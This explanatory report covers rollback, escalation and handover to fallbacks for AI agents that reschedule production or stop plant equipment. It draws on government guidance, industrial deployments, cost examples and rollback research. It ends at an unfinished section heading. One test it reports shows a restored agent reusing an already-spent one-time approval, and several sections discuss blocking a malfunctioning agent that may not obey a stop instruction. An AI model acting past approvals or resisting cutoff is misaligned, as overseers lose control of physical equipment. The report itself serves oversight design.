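# Rollback and escalation for AI agents that can change production schedules or stop equipment

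## What can these agents do, and what does a wrong action cost?

Factories, refineries and power stations have run largely on automatic control for decades. Controllers hold temperatures and pressures steady, scheduling software orders the day's jobs, and people supervise both. In the 2020s, some companies began using AI agents to do part of the supervision and decision-making. An agent here means AI software that chooses actions and carries them out, rather than only recommending them to a person. Depending on its permissions, an agent in a plant may reorder production, bring a repair forward, move a valve or shut a machine down, possibly before anyone has reviewed the decision. A company that allows this needs rollback, which is a way to return the plant or the agent to an earlier known state, and escalation, which is a rule for when the agent must hand a decision to people. How much it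 needs of each depends on what the agent can control and how much harm its mistakes can do.

Governments have published two guides that bear on such agents. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in December 2025. It covers operational technology (OT), the computers, controllers and sensors that run physical equipment. The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in May 2026 with CISA and four other agencies. Neither guide is binding, and they differ on how much an agent should be allowed to do. CISA advises plant owners to limit AI's active control of equipment where no person is in the loop, which leaves room for some such control.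 ASD's ACSC advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Shutting down a compressor and setting a refinery's valves are not low-risk tasks, so a company that followed this advice literally would let an agent do neither. ASD's ACSC wrote mainly about agents built on large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) in ordinary IT systems, but it also addressed the guide to critical infrastructure.

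### The layers of a plant

In a hypothetical plant, one compressor supplies air to two packing lines. An agent reads the compressor's vibration and temperature. The agent can move packing jobs, bring maintenance forward or stop the compressor.

Engineers usually describe such a plant as a stack of levels. CISA uses a common version, the Purdue Model, which numbers them from 0 to 5. Level 0 contains the sensors that measure vibration and temperature, and the actuators, such as motors and valves, that make something move. Level 1 contains the local controllers, small rugged computers that read the sensors many times a second and adjust the motor to keep the air pressure at its setpoint, the target value set by a person or another program. Level 2 is supervisory control, the software and screens used by the operator, the person responsible for running the equipment during a shift, to watch the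 whole line and change setpoints. In a chemical plant, this level is usually a distributed control system, or DCS. Level 3 covers the whole site, including the software that sequences jobs and tracks them through the plant, and the historian, a database of past sensor readings. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks, which handle orders, purchasing and accounts.

The safety instrumented system sits beside the stack, with its own sensors and logic, and stops the process when a hazardous limit is reached. If the air pressure climbs to a dangerous level, it cuts the compressor's motor, whatever the controller, the operator or the agent has ordered. Because it acts only on hazards, it mostly doesn't prevent mistakes that cost money without endangering anyone. It will not keep an agent from stopping a healthy compressor or packing the wrong orders first, and it may well not detect a bearing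 that is slowly wearing out. CISA also advises that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

An agent does not belong to a single level. CISA's table of uses puts predictive models at levels 0 to 3 and LLMs and agents at levels 4 and 5, often with data exported from the plant. Most of the lower-level uses it lists are advisory, such as warning an operator early or forecasting which machine will need repair. The compressor agent, however, takes readings from level 0, rewrites the job list at level 3 and sends its stop command to level 1 or 2. CISA prefers designs that push data out of the OT network and give the AI no standing access back in. An AI that only advises can work that way because a person carries its advice back, but an agent needs a way in for its commands, and its mistakes or an intruder's commands can enter by the same route.

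### From advice to a stopped machine

The permissions a company can give its AI agent differ in how quickly a mistake takes effect and who has a chance to notice it first.

Software that is allowed only to make recommendations might report that a compressor will probably fail within the month, and a planner then decides what to do. A bad recommendation does no harm until somebody accepts it. CISA calls such systems passive and notes that a plant can put their recommendations through its existing procedure for approving changes.

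Rescheduling is the mildest action an agent can take on its own. Manufacturing Dive, a trade publication, gives the example of a machine that is likely to fail. An earlier AI model might flag the problem, while an agent could schedule the maintenance, order the parts, update the production schedule, notify the supervisors and document it all. Often nothing in the plant moves for some hours after such a decision, so people have time to catch a mistake. But restoring the previous schedule doesn't undo effects outside the plant, such as a supplier shipping parts or a technician giving up a Saturday.

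An agent that changes setpoints affects the physical process, but the ordinary controller still makes the adjustments needed to reach the new target. Some agents set the valves themselves. CISA urges caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI updates the control logic, CISA suggests using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes of state as points at which a person steps in. A scheduling agent can take a minute to produce a decision, but a valve may need to be adjusted sooner.

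Stopping equipment is often the cautious choice for the machine itself, but the downtime costs money immediately. In some continuous processes, a sudden stop is also dangerous, for instance when material hardens in the pipes. CISA lists both unnecessary downtime and safety incidents as possible results of an AI's false alarms.

A small setpoint change can cost a few dollars in steam, while a bad schedule can lose a customer, so these permissions shouldn't be read as a progression from harmless to dangerous.

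### How far deployment has gone

AI agents already control equipment directly in several plants. The fullest public account describes a distillation column at Yokkaichi in Japan, which separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. Conventional controllers could not keep the column's liquid level steady as the weather changed, so operators set two valves by hand. In January 2022 the chemical company JSR, which then owned the plant, and Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, had an AI control the valves for 35 consecutive days. The AI had been trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn a high score. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the system after almost a year of trials. Nobody observed any problems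 during the trials, and the column used 40% less steam than under manual control.

Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes software that was first an adviser and then an agent. It trained on a simulator of the plant, then proposed valve settings that operators typed into the DCS, and finally moved the valves itself. During the 35 days, one staff member got several phone calls from operators asking whether it was all right to stop the AI, because it was doing things with the valves that they had not thought of. Staff at the plant recalled that they weren't worried, because they had separate safety instrumentation and could return to ordinary control. The calls suggest that some operators were less sure of their own authority to stop the AI.

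In October 2025 Yokogawa (2025) announced a larger installation at the Fadhili gas plant of Aramco, the Saudi oil company. Several coordinated agents there control the removal of acid gases from natural gas. Yokogawa again trained the agents on a simulator, introduced them in three phases and connected them to the existing control system to keep its safety functions. First results show 10% to 15% less use of steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the gases) and about 5% less use of electricity.

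The Japanese oil company ENEOS and Preferred Networks, a Tokyo software firm, have used AI to run a butadiene extraction unit at the Kawasaki refinery since January 2023 (ENEOS, 2023). In January 2024 they put an AI system in charge of a crude oil distillation unit at the same refinery. That unit has 930 sensors, and the system follows 24 key factors and adjusts 13 valves at once (ENEOS, 2024). ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists both units as in regular operation.

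These are agents in the full sense and have worked for years, but each only makes continuous adjustments within one unit. None of the companies describes an agent that reorders production or decides to shut equipment down. The announcements also give little information about the things rollback and escalation depend on, such as the amount of manual intervention. Yokogawa reports a "significant decrease" in manual intervention at Fadhili without giving a number, and ENEOS's 2024 announcement has no figure for it.

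In the public examples of scheduling, agents come closer to advising than to acting. NVIDIA (2026) describes a reference design, in early access since November 2026, for a "factory manager" agent built on an LLM. The developers who install it define which decisions an operator must review. At a Siemens electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany, agents built on the design respond to a rush order by running simulations that weigh costs, existing orders, supplies and the set-up of the lines, so a planner doesn't have to query each system by hand. NVIDIA does not say that the agents put the new schedule into effect. In its other example, a circuit-board line, the agent acts on a defect alert by arranging a second inspection and sending a robot to carry the board to rework. It also writes a report on the cause of the defect and recommends a correction.

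Surveys give a rough idea of how common these agents are. Industry Today's *Agentic AI* cites an early 2025 poll by the Manufacturing Leadership Council, an industry body, in which 6% of manufacturers were using agentic AI and 24% expected to be within two years. Deloitte's *AI in Manufacturing 2026* reports that 40% of the more than 140 manufacturers surveyed were using "GenAI & Agentic AI". The two figures aren't comparable, because Deloitte's category includes any company with a chatbot that drafts maintenance notes. Deloitte also found that 18% were using physical AI and closed-loop systems, a category closer to the agents in this report because closed-loop software sends its output straight back to the equipment. Only about one in five use cases had spread consistently across sites or the whole enterprise, and 79% of the manufacturers named disruption of operations as a risk.

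*87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey, not specific to manufacturing, of 3,600 decision-makers, more than half of whom have AI that can act on its own. None of these figures shows how many plants let an agent stop a machine without asking. The number is probably small. Ramakrishna Garine, a senior member of the engineers' association IEEE, told Manufacturing Dive that the present state is "semiautomatic", with people still validating anything not foreseen in the plan.

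### What a wrong action costs

Most of the experts Manufacturing Dive interviewed see predictive maintenance as the strongest use for agents. One of them, Chandra Surbhat of the engineering firm Altimetrik, says this is partly because the downside, such as an unnecessary maintenance visit, is manageable. That holds while the agent can only send a technician, but it is less clear once the agent can stop the machine.

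In the invented plant, stopping the compressor also stops both packing lines, which costs $20,000 an hour. Each stop lasts four hours and costs $80,000, whether or not anything was wrong. A failure that nobody prevents costs $600,000. These sums are modest by the standards of heavy industry. NVIDIA cites a Siemens estimate that unplanned downtime costs an average large plant in the sectors surveyed $253 million a year. Leaving both packing lines idle for a full year would cost the invented plant $175 million.

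The agent can make two kinds of error. It can order a shutdown when nothing is wrong (a false stop), or miss a breakdown it could have prevented (a missed failure).

| | Compressor is healthy | Compressor is about to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Agent stops it | $80,000 (false stop) | $80,000 (failure prevented) |
| Agent lets it run | $0 | $600,000 (missed failure) |

One missed failure costs as much as seven and a half false stops, but stopping the compressor whenever the agent is in doubt can still cost more than it saves, because compressors are healthy nearly all the time. CISA advises plant owners to compare an AI system's false alarms with the base rate of true ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that the agent checks the compressor 1,010 times and the machine is about to fail at ten of those checks. The agent catches nine of the ten failures, and it wrongly orders a stop at 5% of the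 1,000 checks when the compressor is healthy. It therefore stops the compressor 59 times, and 50 of those stops are false. The stops cost $4.72 million and the one missed failure costs $600,000, for a total of $5.32 million. With no agent and no other precaution, the ten failures would have cost $6 million, so the agent saves money even though most of its stops are mistakes. If the rate of false stops rises from 5% to 6%, the total rises to $6.12 million, and the plant would do better without the agent.

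False stops are harder to count in practice than in the example. Operators in the control room can see that the compressor has stopped, but not whether the stop prevented a failure. To find out, somebody has to open the machine and inspect the bearing.

The agent can make the same two mistakes with its other permissions. Maintenance done too early wastes a part with months of life left, a risk CISA names in its own fictional case of an AI that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. Maintenance done too late leads to a missed failure. The cost of moving jobs depends on that week's order book, so the example includes no fixed figure for it.

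It also matters whether the agent's mistakes have a common cause. Random errors do not. A passing forklift may shake the floor and make one vibration reading jump, but the next reading is normal, so an agent that waits for several readings to agree will seldom act on such an error. A systematic error recurs in the same direction or under the same conditions. For example, a temperature sensor might read six degrees high after a technician refits it slightly too close to the motor. Its readings all agree, so waiting for more of them raises the agent's confidence without making it more accurate. If these false readings lead the agent to stop the compressor on five warm afternoons in a row, the plant loses $400,000.

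The fault can also lie in the model. CISA warns of drift, a loss of accuracy as a model's input data diverge from its training data, and notes that changes to the production process can affect performance. Yokogawa reported in 2023 that the same model could stay in use at the Yokkaichi column after engineers had modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. In the company's later account, a new and more stable version took over in April 2022, after such a shutdown. Both accounts can be true if the old model would still have worked and the new one was better.

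The direction of a systematic error affects how soon people find it. If the misplaced sensor reads high, the agent keeps stopping the lines and somebody complains within days, but if it reads low, the agent doesn't stop them and its record looks excellent until the compressor breaks. Copying an agent copies either kind of error. ENEOS plans to install its systems at other refineries and later sell them to outside companies, and any flaw in a shared model would spread to those sites.

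## Which actions can be undone, and how?

Suppose the agent in the hypothetical plant wrongly concludes that the compressor needs a new bearing. It moves a packing job to make room for the repair, books a technician and orders the part. An engineer who spots the mistake can restore last week's version of the agent, but that won't move the packing job back or cancel the technician's visit and the order.

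People use "rollback" for three different operations. Restoring the agent returns its software version, settings or memory to an earlier state, which affects only what it does next. Reversing a workflow undoes the completed steps of a task that failed partway, such as by returning a rescheduled job to its original slot when no technician is available. Repairing outside effects addresses things the company no longer controls, such as an order that a supplier has accepted.

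*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction in its survey of research on agents that keep memories and other records between tasks. Of the 435 works coded, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and only 27 with rollback, the rarest capability in the survey. The 27 cover all three operations, and Ding and colleagues think the number is almost certainly too high for outside effects. The figure counts research works, so it doesn't show how many companies can reverse what their agents do. The tests described below ran on cloud software, simulated customer service and scheduling problems, none in a working plant.

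### Restoring the agent

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state at one moment. For an agent like the one that runs the Yokkaichi column, it can be little more than a copy of the trained model and its settings. An LLM agent's checkpoint also has to include its conversation history, its notes to itself and its list of unfinished tasks.

Restoring a checkpoint removes an error only if the checkpoint predates it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an LLM read 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, most of them attempts to answer research questions, and record where each error began. Half of the errors began within the first 18% of the run, usually long before anything visibly failed. A checkpoint from shortly before the visible failure would often have already contained the error.

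Restoring the agent to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Restoring the agent also doesn't fix faults outside it. If a badly fitted temperature sensor gives the compressor agent misleading readings, it will keep doing so after every restore.

### Undoing changes within one system

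Rollback is easiest where a computer holds a complete description of whatever the agent changed. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of LLM agents that repair faults in cloud services without an engineer. A cloud platform keeps a record of how each service should be set up and continually adjusts the running services to match, so STRATUS undoes a change by restoring the old record.

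STRATUS measures the health of the cloud with a severity score, a weighted sum of active alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines. It saves a checkpoint before each repair. One agent then runs up to 20 commands while the software keeps the other agents from changing anything. The repair stands if the score is no higher than when it started. Otherwise, an undo agent reverses the commands, newest first. In one illustration, a repair with a faulty software image raises severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30, and the undo brings it back to 15. STRATUS refuses commands that have no undo or replaces them with ones that do, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

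Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab, a collection of simulated cloud failures. Using GPT-4o, a 2024 model, it solved nine (69.2%), while the best rival agent solved six. With one attempt per problem, STRATUS solved two. When it could retry without first undoing the failed attempt, it solved three, so undoing accounted for six of its nine successes. The retries took time, and STRATUS averaged 812 seconds per problem, against 223 for the best rival.

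STRATUS solved half of 18 problems from a second collection, ITBench, while ITBench's own agent solved 9.2%. That result is weaker than it looks because in eight of the problems STRATUS restarted failing components one by one, which worked only because the simulated faults disappeared after a restart. Chen and colleagues warn that many real faults would persist after a restart.

This carries over only partly to a plant. The period at severity 30 does no lasting harm in a simulated cloud because the undo erases its effects, but a vessel that spends the same few minutes at too high a pressure may be damaged. Returning a setpoint to its old value also doesn't immediately restore the process. The temperature takes time to recover, and the product made in the meantime stays as it is.

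STRATUS also lets only one agent make changes at a time, but a plant can't lock out its operators. Suppose the agent raises the air pressure setpoint from 7.0 to 7.5 bar, and an operator then lowers it to 7.2. An undo that simply restores 7.0 erases the operator's correction. It should first check that the setpoint is still 7.5 and, if it isn't, ask the operator. Software has this problem too. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists a complaint from users of Cursor, an AI coding tool, that its undo also reverted the work of unrelated agents.

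### Reversing a workflow

When the steps of a task run in several systems, some belonging to other companies, no single checkpoint covers them all. Database researchers had a related problem in the 1980s, when long transactions held on to data that shorter ones were waiting for. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed writing a long transaction as a saga, a sequence of smaller transactions that other work can run in between. The database guarantees that either every step finishes or compensating transactions make up for the steps that finished.

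A compensating action is a new action that offsets an earlier one, and it seldom restores the earlier state exactly. A company that cancels an order may owe a fee, and the supplier may have turned away another customer in the meantime. Each step of a saga takes effect immediately, so other people can act on it before the compensating action runs.

The compensating actions usually have to run in the reverse order of the original steps, because later steps depend on earlier ones. In the bearing example, the agent moved a job out of the 14:00 slot and then booked the technician into the gap. The undo has to cancel the technician's booking before it puts the job back, or both will be booked for 14:00.

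*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) automates this for LLM agents. RAC sits between the agent and its tools, the functions through which the agent acts on other systems. Before each action, RAC writes a "pending" entry in a permanent log, then marks the entry as completed or failed afterwards. If an action fails, RAC retries it when the fault looks temporary, then looks for another tool that could do the same job. If that doesn't work either, RAC works backwards through the log and runs the compensating action for each completed one, using logged details such as the booking reference. The agent then receives a summary of what happened and carries on from there.

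Developers can pair actions with compensating actions in advance, such as "book flight" with "cancel flight". If they haven't, RAC has an LLM choose the compensating action. An ordinary program keeps the log and controls the order of the steps, so the LLM can't skip a step, although it can still choose a bad compensating action.

Perera and colleagues compared RAC with a plain LLM agent and with SagaLLM, an earlier system in which an LLM plans the whole task and its compensations beforehand. They had to repair SagaLLM's published code to run it. The customer-service tests come from a public benchmark, and a run could succeed if the agent properly handed the customer to a person. Perera and colleagues made the other three problems by adding failures that the instructions didn't mention, and ran each problem three times.

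| Test | Plain agent | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 82% | 97% | 97% |
| Retail customer service | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Telecom customer service | 45% | 100% | 99% |
| Jobs on three machines, temporary breakdowns | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Jobs on three machines, permanent breakdowns | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Three flight bookings, the last of which fails | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

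The machine problems are the most like a factory. In the version with permanent breakdowns, no schedule works, so the agent succeeds by giving up and leaving nothing half done. RAC did well on both versions, but three runs are very few, and the results changed with the model. The runs in the table used Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the stronger GPT-5.4, the plain agent passed all three runs with permanent breakdowns, and RAC failed all three flight bookings. RAC also didn't always use less time or fewer tokens (the units of text that an LLM processes). In the telecom test, it took 58 seconds and 176,000 tokens, while SagaLLM took 32 seconds and 100,000 tokens.

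If RAC finds no compensating action for a step, it assumes that the step had no side effects, which would be dangerous in a plant. Perera and colleagues chose this default so that harmless actions, such as printing a line of text, wouldn't block a rollback. But venting steam has no compensating action either, so RAC would skip it as harmless. STRATUS has a safer default for a plant: the agent may not act alone when an action has no known undo.

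### Holding actions back

An order can be withdrawn without consequence while it is still waiting in a queue. The plant's software can therefore hold the agent's outward actions, such as purchase orders, customer messages and truck bookings, until a set time has passed or they have been checked by a validator, a separate check that accepts or rejects a proposed action before it takes effect. If the agent's task fails in the meantime, the software deletes the queued actions, and nobody outside the plant sees them. Holding actions delays them, so it suits an order for next week's cartons but not a valve that has to move within seconds.

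Deciding which actions to hold requires knowing beforehand which are hard to undo. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses four grades: exactly reversible, reversible only while some condition is met, compensable at a loss such as a cancellation fee, and irreversible. A person writes down the grades for every tool, and POLAR turns them into a score between 0 and 1. A sequence of actions gets the score of its least reversible step.

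In the main test, POLAR refused any action that scored below 0.80. Kang and colleagues ran it with six LLMs on the same three kinds of customer service, and the agents did better with it in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and service. It helped four of the six models with airline bookings but hurt five in retail, where one model's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. These scores measure completed tasks, so they don't show how much harm the refusals prevented. Still, a factory can't refuse every irreversible action, because it has to ship goods that won't come back. The grades are more useful for choosing which actions to hold and which need a person's approval first.

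### Why a restored agent can order twice

Restoring an agent to an earlier state can cause damage outside its software. Suppose the compressor agent orders a bearing and then crashes, and its software restores the checkpoint from just before the order. The restored agent has no record of the order, so it orders a second bearing.

Ordinary software guards against duplicate orders by giving each request a unique reference. When it retries a request, it sends the same reference, and the supplier's computer ignores the repeat. An LLM agent writes the request again and may generate a new reference, in which case the supplier's computer accepts both orders. Setting the model's randomness to zero doesn't reliably prevent this, because tiny rounding differences in the hardware can still change the text.

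Zheng and colleagues tested the problem with a simulated bank that rejected repeated references. The bank paid twice in all ten trials in which the agent returned to a checkpoint after a payment, and in none of the ten trials in which it did not. They also surveyed 12 major frameworks for building agents and found that none guarantees that an action runs exactly once.

Restoring an agent can also restore an approval it has already used. In another of their tests, this happened with a one-time approval. A server that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted it both times the agent tried, but a server with a list of used approvals refused it. In a plant, the approval might be an operator's permission to stop the compressor once.

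The remedy is to keep a record of released effects that isn't changed when the agent is restored. Zheng and colleagues propose software called ACRFence, which would compare each new request from a restored agent with this record. If the agent repeated an earlier order under a new reference, ACRFence would return the supplier's original reply and send nothing. If the new request differed in substance, for example in the amount or the recipient, ACRFence would block it until someone explicitly marked it as a new course of action. Zheng and colleagues hadn't built ACRFence when they published the proposal, and the comparison would depend on an LLM that could make mistakes. For spare parts, a plant could more simply have ordinary software derive the reference from the repair job number. A second order for the same job would then carry the same reference, whatever the LLM wrote.

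*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) solves part of the problem with software that saves an agent's memory together with its working files and restores both. The software reloads the results of earlier actions from a log instead of repeating the actions, so an order placed before the checkpoint doesn't go out again. But the restored agent may well repeat an order placed after the checkpoint, and its only information about the abandoned attempt is its own summary. If the summary leaves out the order, the supplier may ship two bearings.

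### A schedule rolled back after three hours

Rolling back a production schedule can involve all the techniques described so far. The plant and figures in this example are invented. At 09:00 the agent misreads a due date and rearranges the day's schedule. On line 1 it swaps two jobs scheduled for 14:00 and 16:00. On line 2 it puts a batch of sauce ahead of an urgent order that was scheduled to start at 09:15 and is due at 17:00. It also orders extra jars for the sauce and moves a truck's pickup from 17:00 to 11:00. The planner notices the mistake at noon.

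The planner has to deal with each change separately. Reloading the old schedule won't work because its first three hours are already in the past.

| What the agent changed | Situation at noon | What the planner does | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of two jobs on line 1 | Neither has started | Restores both exactly | $0 |
| Sauce ahead of the urgent order | Half the batch is in jars | Stops and scraps the rest | $6,000 |
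| Line 2's set-up | Set up for jars | Pays for a second changeover | $7,500 |
| Order for extra jars | Supplier has accepted it | Cancels it for a fee | $1,200 |
| Truck pickup | Truck left at 11:00 | Hires a second truck | $1,800 |

The 45-minute changeover costs $7,500, because one idle line costs $10,000 an hour. The truck belongs to a haulier and is carrying other customers' goods, so nobody can call it back. The planner could let the sauce finish and save the $6,000 of ingredients, but the urgent order would then miss its deadline and the customer would cancel it. That order is worth $40,000, so the planner scraps the rest of the batch.

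The rollback costs $16,500 in total, but it is worth doing here because it saves the $40,000 order. If the agent's schedule had been only slightly worse than the old one, the planner should have kept the agent's schedule.

At 09:10 the same rollback would have cost nothing, because line 2 hadn't started its changeover, the supplier allowed free cancellation until 10:00 and the truck was still in the yard. A plant can make rollbacks cheaper by freezing the near-term schedule, so that the agent isn't allowed to change anything due to start soon or move anything into that period. The freeze should last longer than people usually take to notice a bad schedule. A four-hour freeze would have kept the agent from changing the schedule for line 2 or the truck before 13:00, and the rollback at noon would have cost only the $1,200 fee for the jars. Holding purchase orders for a few hours would have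 avoided that fee too. But a freeze also keeps the agent from responding to a real rush order or breakdown within those four hours, so a planner has to handle these.

Before the agent acts, its software should also record how to reverse the action. For the truck, that means the original pickup time and the haulier's booking number. For a setpoint, it means the old value, since "lower it by 0.5 bar" gives the wrong result if somebody has changed the setpoint since. Writing the record first matters if the computer crashes, because a "pending" entry like those in RAC's log shows that an order may have gone out, so somebody knows to ask the supplier.

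Each of these records needs an expiry time. The planner can cancel the jars for free until 10:00 and for a fee until, say, 15:00, and can change the truck's pickup until 11:00. POLAR's grades include actions that are reversible only under a condition, but POLAR checks the condition just before the agent acts. In a plant, the condition often lapses after the action. If the expiry times are on record, the software can warn the planner at 10:45 that only 15 minutes remain to change the pickup. It can also refuse an undo that comes too late, instead of running half of it. When time is short, the expiry times may justify undoing actions out of reverse order. The truck and the jars don't depend on each other, so the planner should first deal with whichever expires sooner.

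### Restarting a machine is not an undo

A stop command may be harder to reverse than it looks, even though it has a matching start command. An LLM asked for the compensating action for "stop compressor" will quite possibly answer "start compressor", and software like RAC would then run that command automatically.

By then the compressor's condition has changed since the stop. A technician may have opened it to look for the fault. Water may have collected in the pipes, or air may still be trapped under pressure. Someone may have closed a valve. A large motor heats up each time it starts, and its manufacturer may allow only a few starts an hour. On the packing lines, which stopped when the air ran out, people may have their hands in the machinery to clear a jam, and the returning air pressure can set the machinery moving. In a continuous process, material may have hardened while the pumps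 stood still.

A restart is therefore a new and hazardous operation with its own checks. Before the operator starts the machine, somebody has to make sure that no one is working on it or the lines it feeds, drain what needs draining and set the valves. A stop should have no automatic inverse in the action log. The software should at most send the operator a request to restart. If the safety instrumented system caused the stop, the agent should have no way to reset it. These checks are one reason a false stop can last for hours, even if someone notices the agent's mistake within minutes.

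### A rollback that made things worse

Rolling back to an earlier version of software assumes that the earlier version still works. In August 2012, Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, discovered during trading hours that its earlier version did not. Its software was conventional automation, not an AI agent, but any plant could make the same mistake with an agent. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock markets, investigated and published the details in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

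Knight had installed new code for routing customers' orders, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on the old function. On the morning of August 1, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth ran the old function. That function no longer counted the shares it had traded, because Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function. As a result, the server kept sending orders that it had already filled. Knight made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes, and it eventually lost over $460 million.

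While looking for the cause, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. The old function was still on those servers too, and customers' orders were still arriving with the flag set to call the new code. More orders therefore triggered the old function, and the damage grew.

Restoring an earlier version of an agent can fail if the plant has changed since that version was in use. If engineers renumber the plant's sensors in October, the September version will read the wrong ones. An engineer who wants to rely on an earlier version has to test it against the plant's current data before an emergency, and again whenever the data change.

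Knight's staff should also have disconnected their system from the market before experimenting with it, because it kept sending orders while they worked. The SEC found that Knight had no supervisory procedures for such an incident and that its technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013). In a plant, the equivalent is to cut off the agent's commands before repairing or restoring the agent, which is possible only if a conventional controller, a fixed schedule or a manual procedure is ready to take over.

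## What takes over when the agent is switched off?

Cutting off an agent stops its commands, but the plant keeps running. In the hypothetical plant, the compressor holds the last pressure the agent set, and the packing lines work through the jobs it had queued. Those instructions may remain suitable for an hour, or for less than a minute. If nothing else is ready to take over, the staff must either stop production or leave a faulty agent in charge while they improvise.

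Most of the direct evidence on handovers comes from cooling systems in buildings and data centres, where AI has controlled real equipment. The rest comes from small laboratory machines and one large failure of conventional automation.

### Four fallbacks

| Fallback | Time to take over | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional controller kept running | Seconds | Usually less efficient than the agent |
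| Last approved schedule | Minutes | Goes out of date |
| Manual operation | Minutes or longer | Needs enough people, in practice |
| Controlled shutdown | Minutes to many hours | Stops production, and the restart is hazardous |

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes an example of the first of these. DeepMind, Google and Trane, a supplier of building-management systems, tested an AI at two commercial cooling plants, one at a university and one in a building with shops, flats and a clinic. The existing rule-based controller ran each plant by default, and the AI's setpoints took effect only after an operator had flipped a switch.

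For a scheduling agent, the fallback is the last schedule a person approved. That schedule goes out of date as jobs finish, machines break and new orders arrive, so the plant also needs a simple rule for whatever it doesn't cover, such as running the job with the earliest due date first.

Some equipment, such as the Yokkaichi column, has no adequate conventional controller. The realistic fallback for the column's two valves is an operator. A controlled shutdown, which takes equipment down in a planned order, is the last resort if nobody can run the plant. Even that isn't always possible. A data centre, for example, can't stop its cooling and keep its servers on.

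### The handover, step by step

Suppose the agent has been setting the compressor's inlet valve directly, and the conventional pressure controller has to take the valve back.

A person or an automatic check first has to detect that the agent should be switched off. Luo and colleagues' system returned to the old controller automatically if the AI broke a constraint by more than the tolerated amount, or if it produced no action because of a bug or contradictory constraints. Staff could also switch the AI off whenever its recommendations made them uncomfortable. For LLM agents that respond to plant faults, *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an engineered fallback take over once a validator has rejected a fixed number of the LLM's proposals, but it gives no performance figures.

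CISA advises plant owners to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, such as when the AI's outputs are no longer good or safe enough, but it gives no numbers. A safety threshold might be a certain pressure, or 30 seconds without fresh sensor data. A performance threshold can be based on what the agent's errors cost. In the earlier example, the agent costs more than it saves once it makes more than 58 false stops in 1,000 checks of a healthy compressor. The plant should remove the agent somewhat before it reaches that rate.

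The next step is to block new commands. The block belongs in the connection between the agent and the plant, because a malfunctioning agent may not obey an instruction to stop. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a hotel cooling system in which only one program can write to the building's controls, and only for units marked as live. Removing a unit's mark stops the AI from controlling it, even if the AI keeps making recommendations.

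Commands the agent sent before it was blocked may still be on their way. If the agent ordered the valve to open to 80% just before the block and a slow network delivers the order a minute later, the order will override the new controller. The software therefore has to cancel outstanding commands or wait for them to finish, and the valve should ignore any agent command that arrives after the handover. If the agent has stopped one pump but not yet started its replacement, somebody has to complete the change or reverse it.

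Then the software matches the new controller to the present state of the process, so that the valve doesn't jump. A typical controller adds a term proportional to the present error (the gap between target and measured pressure) to a running total of past errors. While the agent controls the valve, the idle controller's corrections have no effect, so its total can keep growing. Suppose the valve is 62% open, the pressure is 0.2 bar too low, and the proportional term contributes 10 percentage points per bar, or 2 points. If the total has climbed to 98, the controller will open the valve fully as soon as it takes over. Setting the total to 60 just before the transfer makes the first command 62%, which keeps the valve where it is.

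Ali and colleagues limit the size of each change instead. Their AI's valve command can differ from the last executed command by at most ten percentage points, whoever issued that last command. If a plant applied the same limit to its fallback, moving a valve from 80% to 30% would take five steps. At one step every five minutes, the last would come 20 minutes after the first. In an emergency, moving the valve straight to 30% may be better.

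Matching the numbers can also hide a problem. In one of the cooling plants, a chiller's own thermometer read 2°F higher than the one on the main supply pipe. The AI had learned to set the chiller to 47°F to get water at 45°F. An operator who took over and set it to 45°F would have got water at 43°F. That only wastes energy in a cooling plant, but a similar error could ruin a batch in a chemical plant.

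Authority passes to the conventional controller only at this point. Exactly one controller should be able to move the valve, and the operator's screen should show which one. After a manual shut-off in the cooling trials, the AI could not resume until Trane flipped the switch again.

Finally, the operator checks the valve's measured position and the air pressure to confirm that the new controller is working, since an "AI off" message doesn't show this. A slow process needs watching for longer. When Luo and colleagues compared the AI with the old controller, they discarded the first two hours of data after each handover so that one controller's effects wouldn't be attributed to the other.

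### Switching before the limit

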